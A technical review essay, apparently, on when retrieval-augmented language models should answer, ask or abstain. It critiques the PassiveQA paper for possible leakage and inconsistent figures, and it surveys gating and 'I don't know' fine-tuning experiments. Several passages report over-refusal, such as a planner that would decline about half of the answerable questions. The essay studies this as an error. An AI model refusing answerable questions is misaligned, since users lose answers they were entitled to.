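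Such a component does more than a gate as defined here because it edits the answer, but it still leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Editing can also introduce errors. If a filter removes the sentence requiring two years of service from an answer on redundancy pay, the remaining text says that all employees are entitled to the pay.

### Copying a trained model's choices

For the choice between answering, asking and abstaining, a simple construction refutes Baidya's claim that no gate can get the balance right.

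A gate can match any trained model at choosing which questions to answer. Suppose developers train a copy of a model until it is very good at deciding when to answer, and leave the original unchanged. They then build a gate that runs the trained copy on the same question and passages, and withholds the original's answer whenever the copy asks or abstains. The gated system answers exactly the same questions as the trained copy.

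The two systems can still give different answers. If training also taught the copy to answer some questions that the original gets wrong, the gate will pass the original's wrong answers to those questions. The construction shows only what is possible, and it is wasteful because it needs the same training and then runs two models. A useful gate would have to make similar choices with a much smaller classifier, and whether it could depends on whether the necessary information is easy to find.

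A model's hidden states seem to be a good place to look. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions with passages that did or did not contain the answer. They averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(unanswerable) − mean(answerable)

The result is a direction in the space of possible hidden states. A new question was classified as unanswerable if its hidden state lay further along that direction than a threshold.

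When the direction and the test questions came from the same dataset, this method identified 84% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 82% for Gemma. An ordinary classifier trained on the hidden states identified 87% and 86%. Both did better than prompting the model to abstain when the passage lacked the answer. The hidden states therefore contained information about answerability that the models' replies did not fully reflect, and a gate could use that information.

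On datasets it was not trained on, the classifier's detection of unanswerable questions fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction. However, the classifier transferred better than the direction to MuSiQue's multi-step questions. Lavi and colleagues also found that 26% of the failures they examined had wrong labels in the test data.

They then added the direction to the hidden states while the model was running. When they added enough of it, the model abstained in 96% of cases. When they removed it, the model answered even when the passage was insufficient. This shows that a developer can change a model's tendency to answer without changing its parameters. Unlike a gate, however, this method changes what the model writes, and abstaining on nearly everything is not good judgement.

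A gate usually has more information to use after the model has answered. *HARISSA* (2026) compares probes that read the hidden state before and after the answer. On medical exam questions, AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right rose from 0.63 before to 0.83 after. On a set of reasoning tasks, it rose from 0.81 to 0.92. It was hard to tell from the text of the medical questions how difficult they were, and a classifier that used only that text scored 0.53, close to guessing.

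Access to hidden states may not always be necessary. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes on answers after 48 tokens, before the model had stated its conclusion. Hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for simple features of the text, but they did not beat every text-only method. That last result is encouraging for developers who use a commercial model through an API and can't see its hidden states.

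### Gates with error guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. In a simple version, a developer collects 99 of the model's wrong answers, sorts them by score, and sets the threshold at the 90th-lowest score. The gate then passes only answers that score higher.

Now the model gives another wrong answer. If this answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The answer passes only if its score is in the top ten, so its chance of passing is at most 10%. This limit holds for any scoring method, however badly it ranks the answers.

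The guarantee limits how many wrong answers get through, but it doesn't ensure that most of the answers given are right. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong and the score is a random number. The gate then passes about 10% of both the wrong and the right answers. Only 4% of all questions get a wrong answer, as guaranteed, but the system answers just 10% of questions, and 40% of those answers are still wrong. With a better score, the gate could pass more of the right answers under the same guarantee.

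The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new question and the labelled examples could have come in any order. This assumption can easily fail in a RAG system. If a developer installs a stronger retriever, the remaining wrong passages may be more convincing, and wrong answers may get higher scores. The old threshold would then let more than 10% of wrong answers through. A change in the documents or in the users' questions could have the same effect, and the developer would need new labelled examples.

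The guarantee also applies only on average across all wrong answers. A gate could let through 5% of the wrong answers about holiday pay and 40% of those about redundancy, and still meet a 10% limit overall.

Many gates have no formal guarantee. Phillips and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest coverage while keeping the error on a small labelled set at or below a target of between 5% and 30%. Averaged over the four models, gates based on semantic entropy missed the target by 8.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 10.9 on the biomedical questions. These figures also count a gate as missing the target if it answers nothing.

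### Which limits apply to every gate

A gate that only passes or blocks the model's answers cannot correct a wrong answer or remove a false claim from a long one, even with better signals. Redirecting a question helps only if another source has a better answer.

Most of the other failures are specific to weak gates. A different signal can sometimes detect a consistent mistake that entropy misses, and checking all the passages together can identify evidence that no single passage contains. The poor results of *PassiveQA*'s hand-set gate are therefore weak evidence about gates that read the model's hidden states or evaluate the finished answer.

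If a false document looks exactly like a true one, no gate can tell them apart without outside knowledge. A trained model that reads the same document has the same problem, unless its training happened to include the correct fact. Missing details are easier to handle, because a gate can detect that an answer depends on when the user's job started without having the date.

Baidya's argument for training is stronger when the system needs to ask the user something. A gate can trigger a question, but the model still has to write it. If the model writes a useless question, as it did about the album's sales, a better decision rule could block it but could not replace it with a useful one.

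## PassiveQA's trained planner

Baidya's final system replaces the gate's hand-set rules with a planner, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B that chooses whether to answer, ask or abstain. The planner reached a macro F1 of 55.6%, against 35.3% for the gated pipeline. Baidya takes this 20.3-point gain as proof that a model has to learn the decision in training. But the planner's input differs from the gate's, and Baidya used the correct actions to prepare the planner's input.

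### A graph of facts and gaps

The planner reads short extracts from a knowledge graph instead of the retrieved passages. A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are mostly named people, places and organisations. Each link represents a relation between two nodes. Baidya calls the two nodes and their relation a triple, as in "bloc party | release | silent alarm".

To build the graph, Baidya ran a language-processing program over 105,420 chunks of text. The program picked out the named entities and linked those that a sentence connected, which gave 24,491 links. Baidya then compared each link's meaning with that of its source chunk and deleted about half of the links as unreliable.

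The next step used the correct actions. For each question in the dataset, Baidya adjusted the links associated with its documents, adding 0.20 if the correct action was Answer, adding 0.05 if it was Ask and subtracting 0.10 if it was Abstain. A link's final weight is

weight = min(0.95, 0.5 × similarity to source + 0.5 × action score)

This weighting probably had little effect on the planner, although Baidya presents it as the main novelty of the graph. The weights determine which triples to keep when a question has more than 12, and questions have 2.3 on average. The planner's input does not include the weights.

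Baidya also added 4,295 placeholder nodes for missing facts, all based on questions labelled Ask. A "requires" link connects each placeholder to an existing node. For the question "Where was Bernie born?", the placeholder is attached to the Air Force. A placeholder is supposed to represent a detail the system should request from the user, but a user who asks where Bernie was born can't supply his birthplace.

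### The pension question

One of Baidya's successful examples is "Am I eligible for the pension plan?" The planner's input includes two triples for the plan's requirements, employment type and years of service, and a third that links the plan to a placeholder. A separate field lists "employment type" and "years of service" as missing variables.

The planner replies in a fixed four-step template. It names the subject of the question, reports what the graph contains, compares the known variables with the missing ones, and explains its choice. It then gives its decision, Ask, and a question for the user: "Regarding pension plan: could you specify employment type?"

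Ask is the right action, and the reply requests something the user probably knows. However, the input already listed what was missing, so the planner only had to copy the first item. For the question about redundancy pay, a system would have to read the clause and notice that the answer depends on length of service, which the user had not mentioned.

The same example appears in Baidya's code repository, with a fictional company added. The person running the code types in the known variables, the triples and the missing variables. A working system would need another component to list the missing variables, and that component would perform much of the task that Baidya attributes to the planner.

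### Training the planner

Baidya trained the planner with LoRA, a method introduced in *LoRA* (2021) that freezes a model's original parameters and trains small matrices added to its layers. The added matrices contained about 83 million parameters, or 1.15% of the total. LoRA probably did not limit the planner's performance much. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports a 2025 finding from Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when configured correctly.

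The planner was trained on 9,000 examples, each seen twice. Each example paired an input with a target reply that a program had written by filling in the four-step template. Training adjusted the added matrices to make every word of that reply more likely. The average reply has 138 words, and only one of them is the decision, so training mostly taught the planner to reproduce the template. None of its replies to 5,218 test questions was malformed, but it often chose the wrong action.

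Some of the examples taught the planner poor behaviour, namely responding to a question by asking the user for the answer. In the QuAC example where the system asks the user how well an album sold, the user first asks when the album was released. The system responds by asking the user for the release date, and Baidya's data then lists the date as resolved.

The examples from ShARC, the set of questions about government rules, have a different problem. Baidya took their missing variables from the "evidence" field, which holds facts the user has already supplied, according to the dataset's documentation, *Shaping Answers with Rules through Conversation*. In one example, the user mentions living in Cyprus, and the evidence field records a "yes" to "Do you live in Cyprus?" A planner that treats such an item as missing would ask for something the user had already told it. In the documentation's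 examples of questions that call for a follow-up, the evidence field is empty.

The documentation also tells developers to leave the evidence out of a model's input, which should contain only the rule, the question, the conversation so far and the scenario (a short account of the user's circumstances). The planner's input has no field for the scenario, which Saeidi and colleagues included because it can settle points that the system would otherwise have to ask about.

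### The published results

Baidya gives an F1 score for each of the planner's actions but not for the gate's, so the gate's scores below come from the question counts reconstructed earlier.

| | Gated pipeline | Planner |
|---|---:|---:|
| F1 for Answer | about 46% | 71.2% |
| F1 for Ask | about 41% | 32.6% |
| F1 for Abstain | about 19% | 63.4% |
| **Macro F1** | 35.3% | 55.6% |
| Abstain recall | 13.3% | 58.1% |
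| Test questions | probably 450 | 5,218 |

The planner outperformed the hand-set gate only at answering and abstaining. It was worse at recognising when to ask, the action that sets PassiveQA apart from most earlier work.

The planner chose the right action for 78.4% of single-turn questions, which have no earlier conversation, but for only 25.6% of multi-turn ones. Choosing among the three actions at random would be right about 33% of the time. Baidya blames the low multi-turn score on the limit of 512 tokens per example, which cut off earlier conversation that might show who a word like "she" refers to.

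That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Baidya's published instructions for the planner are about 225 words long, and in the training set, question inputs average 108 words and replies 138. Together they would normally exceed 512 tokens, so if Baidya trained with these instructions, the limit affected many single-turn examples too. The doubtful Ask labels from QuAC, which supplies many of the multi-turn questions, may also contribute to the gap.

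Single-turn questions may also be easy because their labels are predictable. All HotpotQA questions are labelled Answer. A planner that had memorised the usual label for each of ContractNLI's 17 statements could often be right without any information about the contract. It would be right 85.8% of the time for the statement about reverse engineering, which Baidya uses as an example of a correct abstention.

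Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In the test set, 58.5% of the questions are multi-turn, so the two accuracy figures imply an overall accuracy of 47.5%, but Baidya's repository gives 55.6%. In Baidya's error analysis, the planner wrongly abstained on 15 of 30 Ask questions, although the test set has 2,025 Ask questions. Abstaining on half of those would mean about 1,010 wrong abstentions, but the planner's F1 and recall for Abstain imply only about 485. The error analysis therefore seems to describe a different, smaller test.

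In the abstract, Baidya says the planner reduces hallucination, but the paper gives no hallucination rate for the planner. In the repository, Baidya reports a drop from 42.7% to 33.8%, the paper's figures for the baseline and the gated pipeline.

The planner's own rate must have been lower if its F1 for Answer is correct. The test set has 1,265 questions labelled Answer. Even if the planner answered all of them, an F1 of 71.2% allows at most

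2 × 1,265 × (1 − 0.712) / 0.712 ≈ 1,023

false answers, or 19.6% of the 5,218 questions. At most 45% of its answers would then be false, against 63% for the gated pipeline. On paper, the planner was much better than the gate at choosing which questions to answer.

### Clues to the correct action

The planner may owe some of this success to leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage as a misleading link between a model's input and the correct output that arises from how researchers collected or prepared the data. A model can exploit the link in a test but not in real use. One study the paper discusses predicted whether patients had high blood pressure from data that included whether they took drugs for it.

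The planner's list of missing variables could reveal the correct action in the same way. For most questions, Baidya had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, write the list. The list had to be empty if the correct action was Answer, so any entry in it rules out Answer.

An empty list may be almost as informative. The test questions have an average of 0.80 missing variables. Since the Answer questions have none, the others must average about 1.06. If nearly all of those have exactly one, an empty list almost always means Answer. A simple program could then answer whenever the list was empty and otherwise choose at random between asking and abstaining. Its F1 would be 100% for Answer and about 50% for each of the other actions. That gives a macro F1 of about 67%, compared with the planner's 55.6%.

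Baidya added nearby placeholder triples to the inputs of Ask questions and removed all placeholders from those of Answer questions. During training, placeholders therefore appeared only with questions the planner should not answer, which gave it another clue to the correct action.

Baidya also appears to have built the graph before splitting the questions into training and test sets. The correct actions for test questions would then have influenced the link weights, and the graph could have included placeholders made specifically for Ask questions in the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan classify this kind of shared preparation as leakage. Baidya kept each conversation entirely within the training or test set, but this does not prevent the leakage.

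Whether the planner received all these clues during the test is less certain. Baidya's statistics for the test set include missing variables, and the planner's instructions list them as part of its input. But a planner that could rely on the list of missing variables should have scored well above 71.2% for Answer.

One of the published errors also suggests that Baidya did not always filter the placeholders at test time. The question was whether a contract allowed the receiving party to share confidential information with employees. The correct action was Answer, but the input contained a placeholder, and the planner chose Ask. Baidya explains that the placeholder came from a different question about the same text. The filter should have removed it. If the test inputs were unfiltered, the planner made this error by applying a rule it had learned from the training data.

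Baidya could largely settle the matter by rerunning the test with the list of missing variables left blank and the placeholders removed. A large drop in the score would show that the planner had relied on them.

### The answerable questions that Baidya removed

Before training, Baidya filtered the pool of about 61,000 questions. He removed Answer questions whose graph extract was empty or mentioned nothing known from the question, and Ask questions whose input did not indicate that anything was missing. The counts before filtering are estimates based on Baidya's percentages.

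| Correct action | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer | about 30,400 | 8,141 | 27% |
| Ask | about 17,600 | 13,738 | 78% |
| Abstain | about 13,000 | 12,952 | nearly all |

This makes the test easier for a reason unrelated to the list of missing variables. About 39% of the test questions have no triples, and none of those can have the label Answer, so the planner could rule out answering them from the empty graph extract alone. They make up about half of all the questions that the planner should not answer.

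An empty extract would be much less informative in real use. Baidya removed 14,386 of the original Answer questions, about 47%, because the graph had nothing on them. The planner is instructed to abstain by default in such cases. If it followed this instruction, it would refuse nearly half of the answerable questions in Baidya's own pool, including many that a document search might have answered. The published scores don't include these over-refusals.

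Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar fault in a study that predicted autism. The researchers excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so their results probably looked better than they would have on the general population.

The filter may also explain the planner's error on the question "What is the GDP of Iceland?" The graph extract contained two triples, one placing Iceland in the North Atlantic and one giving its nickname, "land of fire and ice". The planner chose Answer when it should have abstained, and the answering step then made up a figure.

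Baidya's explanation is that the planner had not learned to check whether the facts in the graph were of the right kind. The training data did little to teach this check, because every Answer question that survived the filter had at least one triple about something known from the question. The Iceland question had two such triples, so its input looked like that of an answerable question even though neither triple concerned the economy. A distracting passage can mislead an ordinary RAG system in much the same way.

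The examples may be illustrations that Baidya wrote rather than real test questions. Baidya attributes the Iceland question to QuAC, but Choi and colleagues chose mainly articles about people for that dataset. Another supposed QuAC example refers to a talk given in 2019, a year after the dataset came out. The pension triples are also odd, since Baidya allowed only named entities into the graph, and neither "pension plan" nor "employment type" is normally one. The examples help explain how the planner should work and how it can fail, but they are little evidence of how often it fails.

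Baidya acknowledges that the planner trained on only about a quarter of the filtered questions, that many inputs had no triples, and that GPT-4o-mini may have made mistakes in the lists of missing variables. Baidya calls the result both a proof of concept and a lower bound, and predicts a macro F1 of about 67% after a full training run. More training might well raise the score on this test. But the score would be a lower bound on performance in real use only if the test were at least as hard as real use, and the filter and the possible leakage both make the test easier.

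### The planner is a learned gate

Even a flawless test of the planner would not show that training beats gating, because the planner only decides what should happen to a question. If it chooses Answer, a separate step searches the documents and has Mistral write the answer. The prompt for that step instructs Mistral to use only the retrieved text but does not mention declining. When the planner wrongly chose Answer for the Iceland question, no later step could stop the false figure.

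Baidya did not train the answering model to withhold answers. In the repository's example, Baidya passes a single model to the whole pipeline, so the answering step may run with the planner's LoRA matrices attached. But those matrices were trained only to write the planner's replies, not to answer questions from retrieved text.

The planner is therefore a learned gate, and Baidya describes the system in the repository as "a three-action epistemic decision gate". A developer could place it in front of a different answering model without changing that model. If its advantage held up in a fair test, that would be evidence that a better gate can overcome the limit Baidya attributes to gates in general.

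The experiment also does not isolate the benefit of learning the decision rule, because the hand-set gate and the planner used different inputs and were tested on different questions. The gate used scores from retrieved passages, while the planner used graph triples and a list of missing variables. The proportions of the three actions in the two tests matter less, since random guessing would score a macro F1 of about 33% on either.

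A fairer comparison of hand-set and learned decisions uses ShARC. Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Conversational QA*, wrote a short program that chose between yes, no, "irrelevant" and a further question. It replied "irrelevant" if there was no scenario or earlier conversation and the question shared few words with the rule. If the rule had more conditions than the system had asked about, the program asked about the next one. Otherwise it repeated the user's last yes or no.

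This program chose the right type of response 63.7% of the time. A trained model based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model than Mistral, was right 68.6% of the time. The program did well because ShARC contains regular patterns that a few rules can exploit, and the trained models seemed to rely on those patterns too. When Verma and colleagues altered the dataset to weaken the patterns and retrained the BERT model, the program scored 56.5% and the BERT model 66.0%. Learning the decision rule improved accuracy by about 5 points on the original data and 10 on the altered version.

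## Fine-tuning the same model to say "I don't know"

Baidya's planner decides how to handle a question but does not write the answer, so its results don't show whether training the answering model itself would make it abstain. Joren and colleagues had already tested this in an appendix to *Sufficient Context* by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the model Baidya later used. Their fine-tuned models abstained less often than the original and gave more wrong answers.

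### Three training sets

The gate in *Sufficient Context* used a 24-billion-parameter model to label the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient. Running a model of that size to supervise one with 7 billion parameters would be wasteful, so Joren and colleagues tried training Mistral directly. They took 2,000 questions with their retrieved text from MuSiQue, and another 2,000 from HotpotQA, and made three training sets from each:

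- Mix 1 kept the correct answer to every question.
- Mix 2 replaced 400 of the answers (20%), chosen at random, with "I don't know".
- Mix 3 also replaced 400 answers, but only for questions whose text the automatic rater had labelled insufficient.

Mixes 2 and 3 contain the same number of "I don't know" replies, so comparing them shows whether it matters which questions get one. In both training and testing, the prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The untrained Mistral got the same instruction.

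### Fewer abstentions and more wrong answers

The results for 500 test questions from each dataset were:

| | MuSiQue: correct | Abstained | Wrong | HotpotQA: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained, no retrieval | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Mix 1 (answers only) | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
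| Mix 2 (random) | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| Mix 3 (insufficient text) | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Mix 3 should have taught the model to abstain when the text was insufficient, but abstention fell from 11.8% to 2.2% on MuSiQue and from 9.2% to 2.0% on HotpotQA. Wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8% on MuSiQue and from 44.2% to 56.8% on HotpotQA. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95% margins of error are about three percentage points for abstention and six for wrong answers.

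Training on correct answers alone removed abstention entirely, and adding 400 "I don't know" replies restored very little of it. Choosing the questions by their text may not have helped. Mix 3 led to 11 abstentions on MuSiQue and 10 on HotpotQA, compared with 6 and 4 for Mix 2, but differences that small could be due to chance.

Answering more questions was not the only reason the fine-tuned models made more errors. The untrained model answered 28.8% of all MuSiQue questions correctly, while the Mix 3 model would have reached only 25.2% even if all its abstentions had been correct answers. On HotpotQA, the untrained model got 46.6% right, and Mix 3 would have reached at most 43.2%.

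Joren and colleagues describe these results more favourably than is warranted. They write that fine-tuning can raise Mistral's abstention rate, but this is true only compared with Mix 1. They also write that the fine-tuned models have a higher rate of correct answers "in many cases", but only one of the six (Mix 1 on MuSiQue) gave more correct answers than the model with retrieval and no fine-tuning.

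The trial shows that training a model on examples of abstention does not guarantee that it will abstain more. The gate did better in this paper because, at equal coverage, it raised accuracy among the answers given. A gate also leaves the answers unchanged, whereas training with "I don't know" replies lowered Mistral's share of correct answers by at least five percentage points on each dataset. But Joren and colleagues ran the gate on Gemini, GPT-4o and Gemma, not Mistral, so they did not compare the two methods on the same model.

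### Two recipes for one model

Baidya fine-tuned the same version of Mistral, also with LoRA, and reported much better recall for Abstain than the hand-set gate's. Almost everything else about the two recipes differs:

| | "I don't know" trial | PassiveQA planner |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads | Question and retrieved text | Question, graph extract, lists of known and missing details |
| Model writes | A bare answer or "I don't know" | Four reasoning steps, then an action |
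| Training examples | 2,000 per dataset | 9,000 |
| Examples that teach answering | 80% in Mixes 2 and 3 | 30% |
| LoRA rank | 4 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Parameter updates | 125 (MuSiQue), 250 (HotpotQA) | About 560 |
| Saved version chosen by | Share of correct answers | Lowest error on validation data |

The rank sets the size of the matrices that LoRA adds to the model, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves them. The number of examples, the batch size and the number of passes through the data determine the number of updates.

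Several of these differences could explain why Mistral stopped abstaining, but Joren and colleagues did not vary the settings one at a time, so these explanations are hypotheses.

The small adapter and low learning rate may have limited the model too much for it to learn when to abstain. They were clearly enough to change its behaviour, since Mix 1 eliminated abstention with the same settings. The paper also reports that training "was not smooth" and that versions saved at different points gave very different results. Still, learning to answer every question is simpler than learning to tell sufficient text from insufficient text, which may need more training.

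Their method of choosing which version to keep also works against abstention. They compared the model after one and two passes through the data and kept the one with more correct answers, and "I don't know" never counts as correct. If one version got 23% right and 37% wrong and abstained on the other 40%, while the other got 24% right and 76% wrong, they would keep the second.

Mistral's results may also reflect that it had to answer or say "I don't know" without first writing down what the text contained. The planner wrote out its reasoning before deciding, but its input already listed the missing details, so its better results can't be credited to the reasoning alone.

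The prompt is a less likely cause. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of its training prompts. Accuracy on those questions dropped to zero when the test prompts left the instruction out. But Mistral rarely abstained even though it had the instruction in both training and testing.

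### What the other examples teach

The most obvious possible cause is the training mix, because four fifths of the examples in Mixes 2 and 3 still taught the model to answer. Only 44% of the HotpotQA questions that Joren and colleagues drew on had sufficient text, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples in Mix 3 did not. They changed 400 of those answers to "I don't know" and left about 720 in place. Mix 3 therefore paired insufficient text with a definite answer almost twice as often as with "I don't know".

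An earlier experiment suggests why this could matter. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions without retrieval. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by counting the original model's errors in 12 attempts. One training set had "I don't know" as the reply to every unfamiliar question, and another had the same number of these replies placed at random. The model trained on the first set abstained more as the test questions became less familiar, while the model trained on the second abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

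Kang and colleagues explain this as a kind of blind guess. A model cannot easily learn the right answer to an unfamiliar question from one example, but it can learn what sort of reply such questions usually get, and it then replies that way to unfamiliar questions in the test. If most unfamiliar questions in training had specific answers, it invents a specific answer. On this account, Mix 3 mostly taught Mistral to guess, although Mistral can sometimes answer from text that the rater calls insufficient.

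Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect of the other examples more directly. They broke the answers in a training set into single claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each to find out whether it knew the claim. They then built three training sets, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers to the same prompts. The sets differed in how many of the factual claims in those answers the model already knew. After training, each model had to write biographies of 500 people:

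| Claims the model already knew | Refusals, out of 500 | Supported claims in the biographies it wrote |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same 302 refusals had a large effect in one training set and almost none in the other two. They made up only 14.5% of the examples, so the 20% share in Mistral's training was not necessarily too low. However, the answers got somewhat shorter as the share of known claims fell, and the experiment used one model without retrieval. Even so, it is the best evidence that examples that teach answering can cancel the effect of examples that teach abstention.

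Becker and colleagues tested their main method on a set of questions, half of which were unanswerable because an invented word replaced a real noun. The model refused 79.1% of the unanswerable questions after training with this method, compared with 50.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But their precision figures imply that it also refused more of the answerable questions, about 47% compared with 24%. The share of questions that it handled correctly therefore rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%.

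### How many abstentions to include

Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved text. They tried making between 10% and 30% of the training examples unanswerable, and report that 22% worked best and that the model refused too often above 26%.

The 22% figure is hard to reuse because it does not match the paper's own counts. The final training data has 17,795 refusal examples out of 98,648, or 18%. All the refusal examples came in the second of two training stages, where they made up 46% of the examples.

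The order of training mattered a great deal. When Katerenchuk and colleagues mixed all the data together, the model refused about 120 of 258 test questions (46.5%), and about 47 of those refusals (39%) were correct. When they trained it in two stages, it refused about 34 (13.2%), and about 19 of those refusals (56%) were correct. The mixed model's correct refusals imply that the test contains at least 47 unanswerable questions, so the staged model declined at most 40% of them. The staged model refused fewer questions needlessly, but it also answered at least 28 that it should have declined.

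The share of unanswerable training problems that works also depends on the model. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports results for models trained by reinforcement learning with different shares. At 10%, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 80% of the unanswerable test problems, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused only about 15%. At 30%, both refused at least 90%. Higher shares often lowered accuracy on answerable problems.

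### Training on answers the model would not have given

The correct answers in the training data may themselves have done harm, because people wrote them without regard to what Mistral knew or how it would have replied. In *Post-training an LLM for RAG?*, Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training Llama 3 models with retrieved passages. One used answers written by people, and the other used the model's own correct answers, or one of its own refusals if it had produced no correct answer.

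With the human answers, the refusal rate fell by two points for the 8-billion-parameter model and one point for the 70-billion-parameter model. With self-generated replies, it fell by one point for the smaller model and rose by seven for the larger. The larger model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 73.8% to 80.1% with self-generated replies and to 75.2% with the human answers. However, the original model could answer 54.2% of the questions that the larger model refused after training on self-generated replies, so many of those refusals were over-refusals.

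Training on human answers therefore doesn't always eliminate abstention as thoroughly as Mix 1 did. The true fall may be larger than one or two points, though, because Finlayson and colleagues found that many of the "refusals" after this training were replies that ignored the question. The two methods also differ in which questions get refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

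Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate on familiar ones, which might explain Mistral's loss of correct answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 familiar facts and 8,000 unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy on other familiar facts ended at 78.0%, compared with 95.8% after training on familiar facts alone. Changing the LoRA rank did not solve the problem. Updating only the model's attention layers, which move information between words, kept accuracy at 93.1%, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

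Mistral's training may have ended before this forgetting began. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked in the first one or two passes through the data and then declined, and Mistral was trained for only one or two. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that the damage came quickly, while the model learned the new facts more slowly. Neither experiment gave the model retrieved text to answer from.

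### Separating the possible causes

Joren and colleagues saved one version of each model after one pass through the training data and another after two, and published results only for the version with more correct answers. The easiest check is to measure how often the unreported versions abstained, which needs no new training. If they abstained much more often than the published ones, the selection rule explains part of the result.

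To test the training mix, a researcher could remove the 720 or so HotpotQA examples that pair insufficient text with a definite answer. That leaves about 880 examples with sufficient text, and adding 220 "I don't know" examples with insufficient text gives a set of 1,100. The comparison set would be 1,100 random examples from Mix 3, of which about 220 (20%) would also have "I don't know" as the reply. If only the first set makes Mistral abstain, the removed examples were preventing it from abstaining. Another version could choose the training reply for each example by whether the model can answer with the passages it has, as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does.

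Training on each set twice, once with the original LoRA settings and once with Baidya's, would show whether the adapter and learning rate matter. Repeating those four runs with each reply preceded by a sentence on what the text contains or lacks would show whether training on bare answers matters. The researcher would then need to compare all eight models at equal coverage.

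## Gate, training and both on one model

A fair test of Baidya's thesis would compare a gate, abstention training and the two together on a single model. The closest published experiment is in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (AAAI 2026). Training helped more than their gate, and the combination scored highest. However, every passage in that comparison was irrelevant, so a system could gain a lot by ignoring the passages.

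### Four states of knowledge

Because a model can answer from memory as well as from the passages, Zhou and colleagues sort questions into four groups, and the model should abstain in only one of them:

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Answer | Answer from memory |
| **Model does not know it** | Answer from the passages | Abstain |

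In one of their examples, the question is when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. The retrieved passage describes a bobsleigh event on February 14, which doesn't show when the Games ended. A model that has learned that they ended on February 20 should still give that date, and replying "I don't know" would be an over-refusal. In another example, the question is who won the 2022 Citrus Bowl, an American college football game, and the passage is about a different game. A model that hasn't learned who won should abstain.

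This standard suits general knowledge. A system that must answer only from a company's documents should abstain in both examples.

The researchers classified questions as known or unknown to a model by asking each one repeatedly without documents and grading the answers. The published rates for Qwen2.5 7B are consistent with a test of 300 questions, 152 known and 148 unknown. The overall score is the share of the 300 that a system either answered correctly or properly declined. As a baseline for the results below, a system that declined every question would score 148/300, or 0.493.

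### Two kinds of training and a two-stage gate

R-tuning (2024) finds the training questions that a model gets wrong, then fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to those and to answer the rest correctly. Many later methods build their training data in a similar way. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that such training can make a model decline to answer too often or, in other cases, too rarely.

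The R-tuning examples contain no retrieved text. In-context fine-tuning adds passages to each example, and Zhou and colleagues tried several versions. In one (here called irrelevant-passage training), every passage was irrelevant, and the target reply was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" otherwise. In another (here called relevant-passage training), every passage was relevant and the target was always the correct answer, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to abstain.

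Their gate relies on how consistently the model answers. The model answers a question 16 times, and the agreement is

agreement = (samples that match the most common answer) / 16

If 14 of the 16 samples give February 20, agreement is 0.875. A simple gate withholds the answer when agreement, or a similar measure, is too low.

The two-stage gate first measures the model's uncertainty without the passages. If that is low, the system can answer from memory and ignore them. The gate also measures how much the uncertainty changes when the model reads the passages, which helps show whether they supply the answer. If neither memory nor the passages seem to contain the answer, the gate applies the ordinary threshold and may abstain. The researchers tuned all the thresholds on a separate set of questions. The gate is slow because it would need 32 sampled answers per question, 16 with the passages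 and 16 without.

### The two-by-two comparison

For questions with ten irrelevant passages, the overall scores were:

| | No gate | Two-stage gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| **No training** | 0.290 | 0.523 |
| **Irrelevant-passage training** | 0.620 | 0.729 |

The gate alone raised the score by 23.3 percentage points, training alone by 33.0, and both together by 43.9. The combined gain is less than the 56.3-point sum of the separate gains, so the two overlap. Adding the gate to the trained model gained 10.9 points, and adding training to the gated model gained 20.6.

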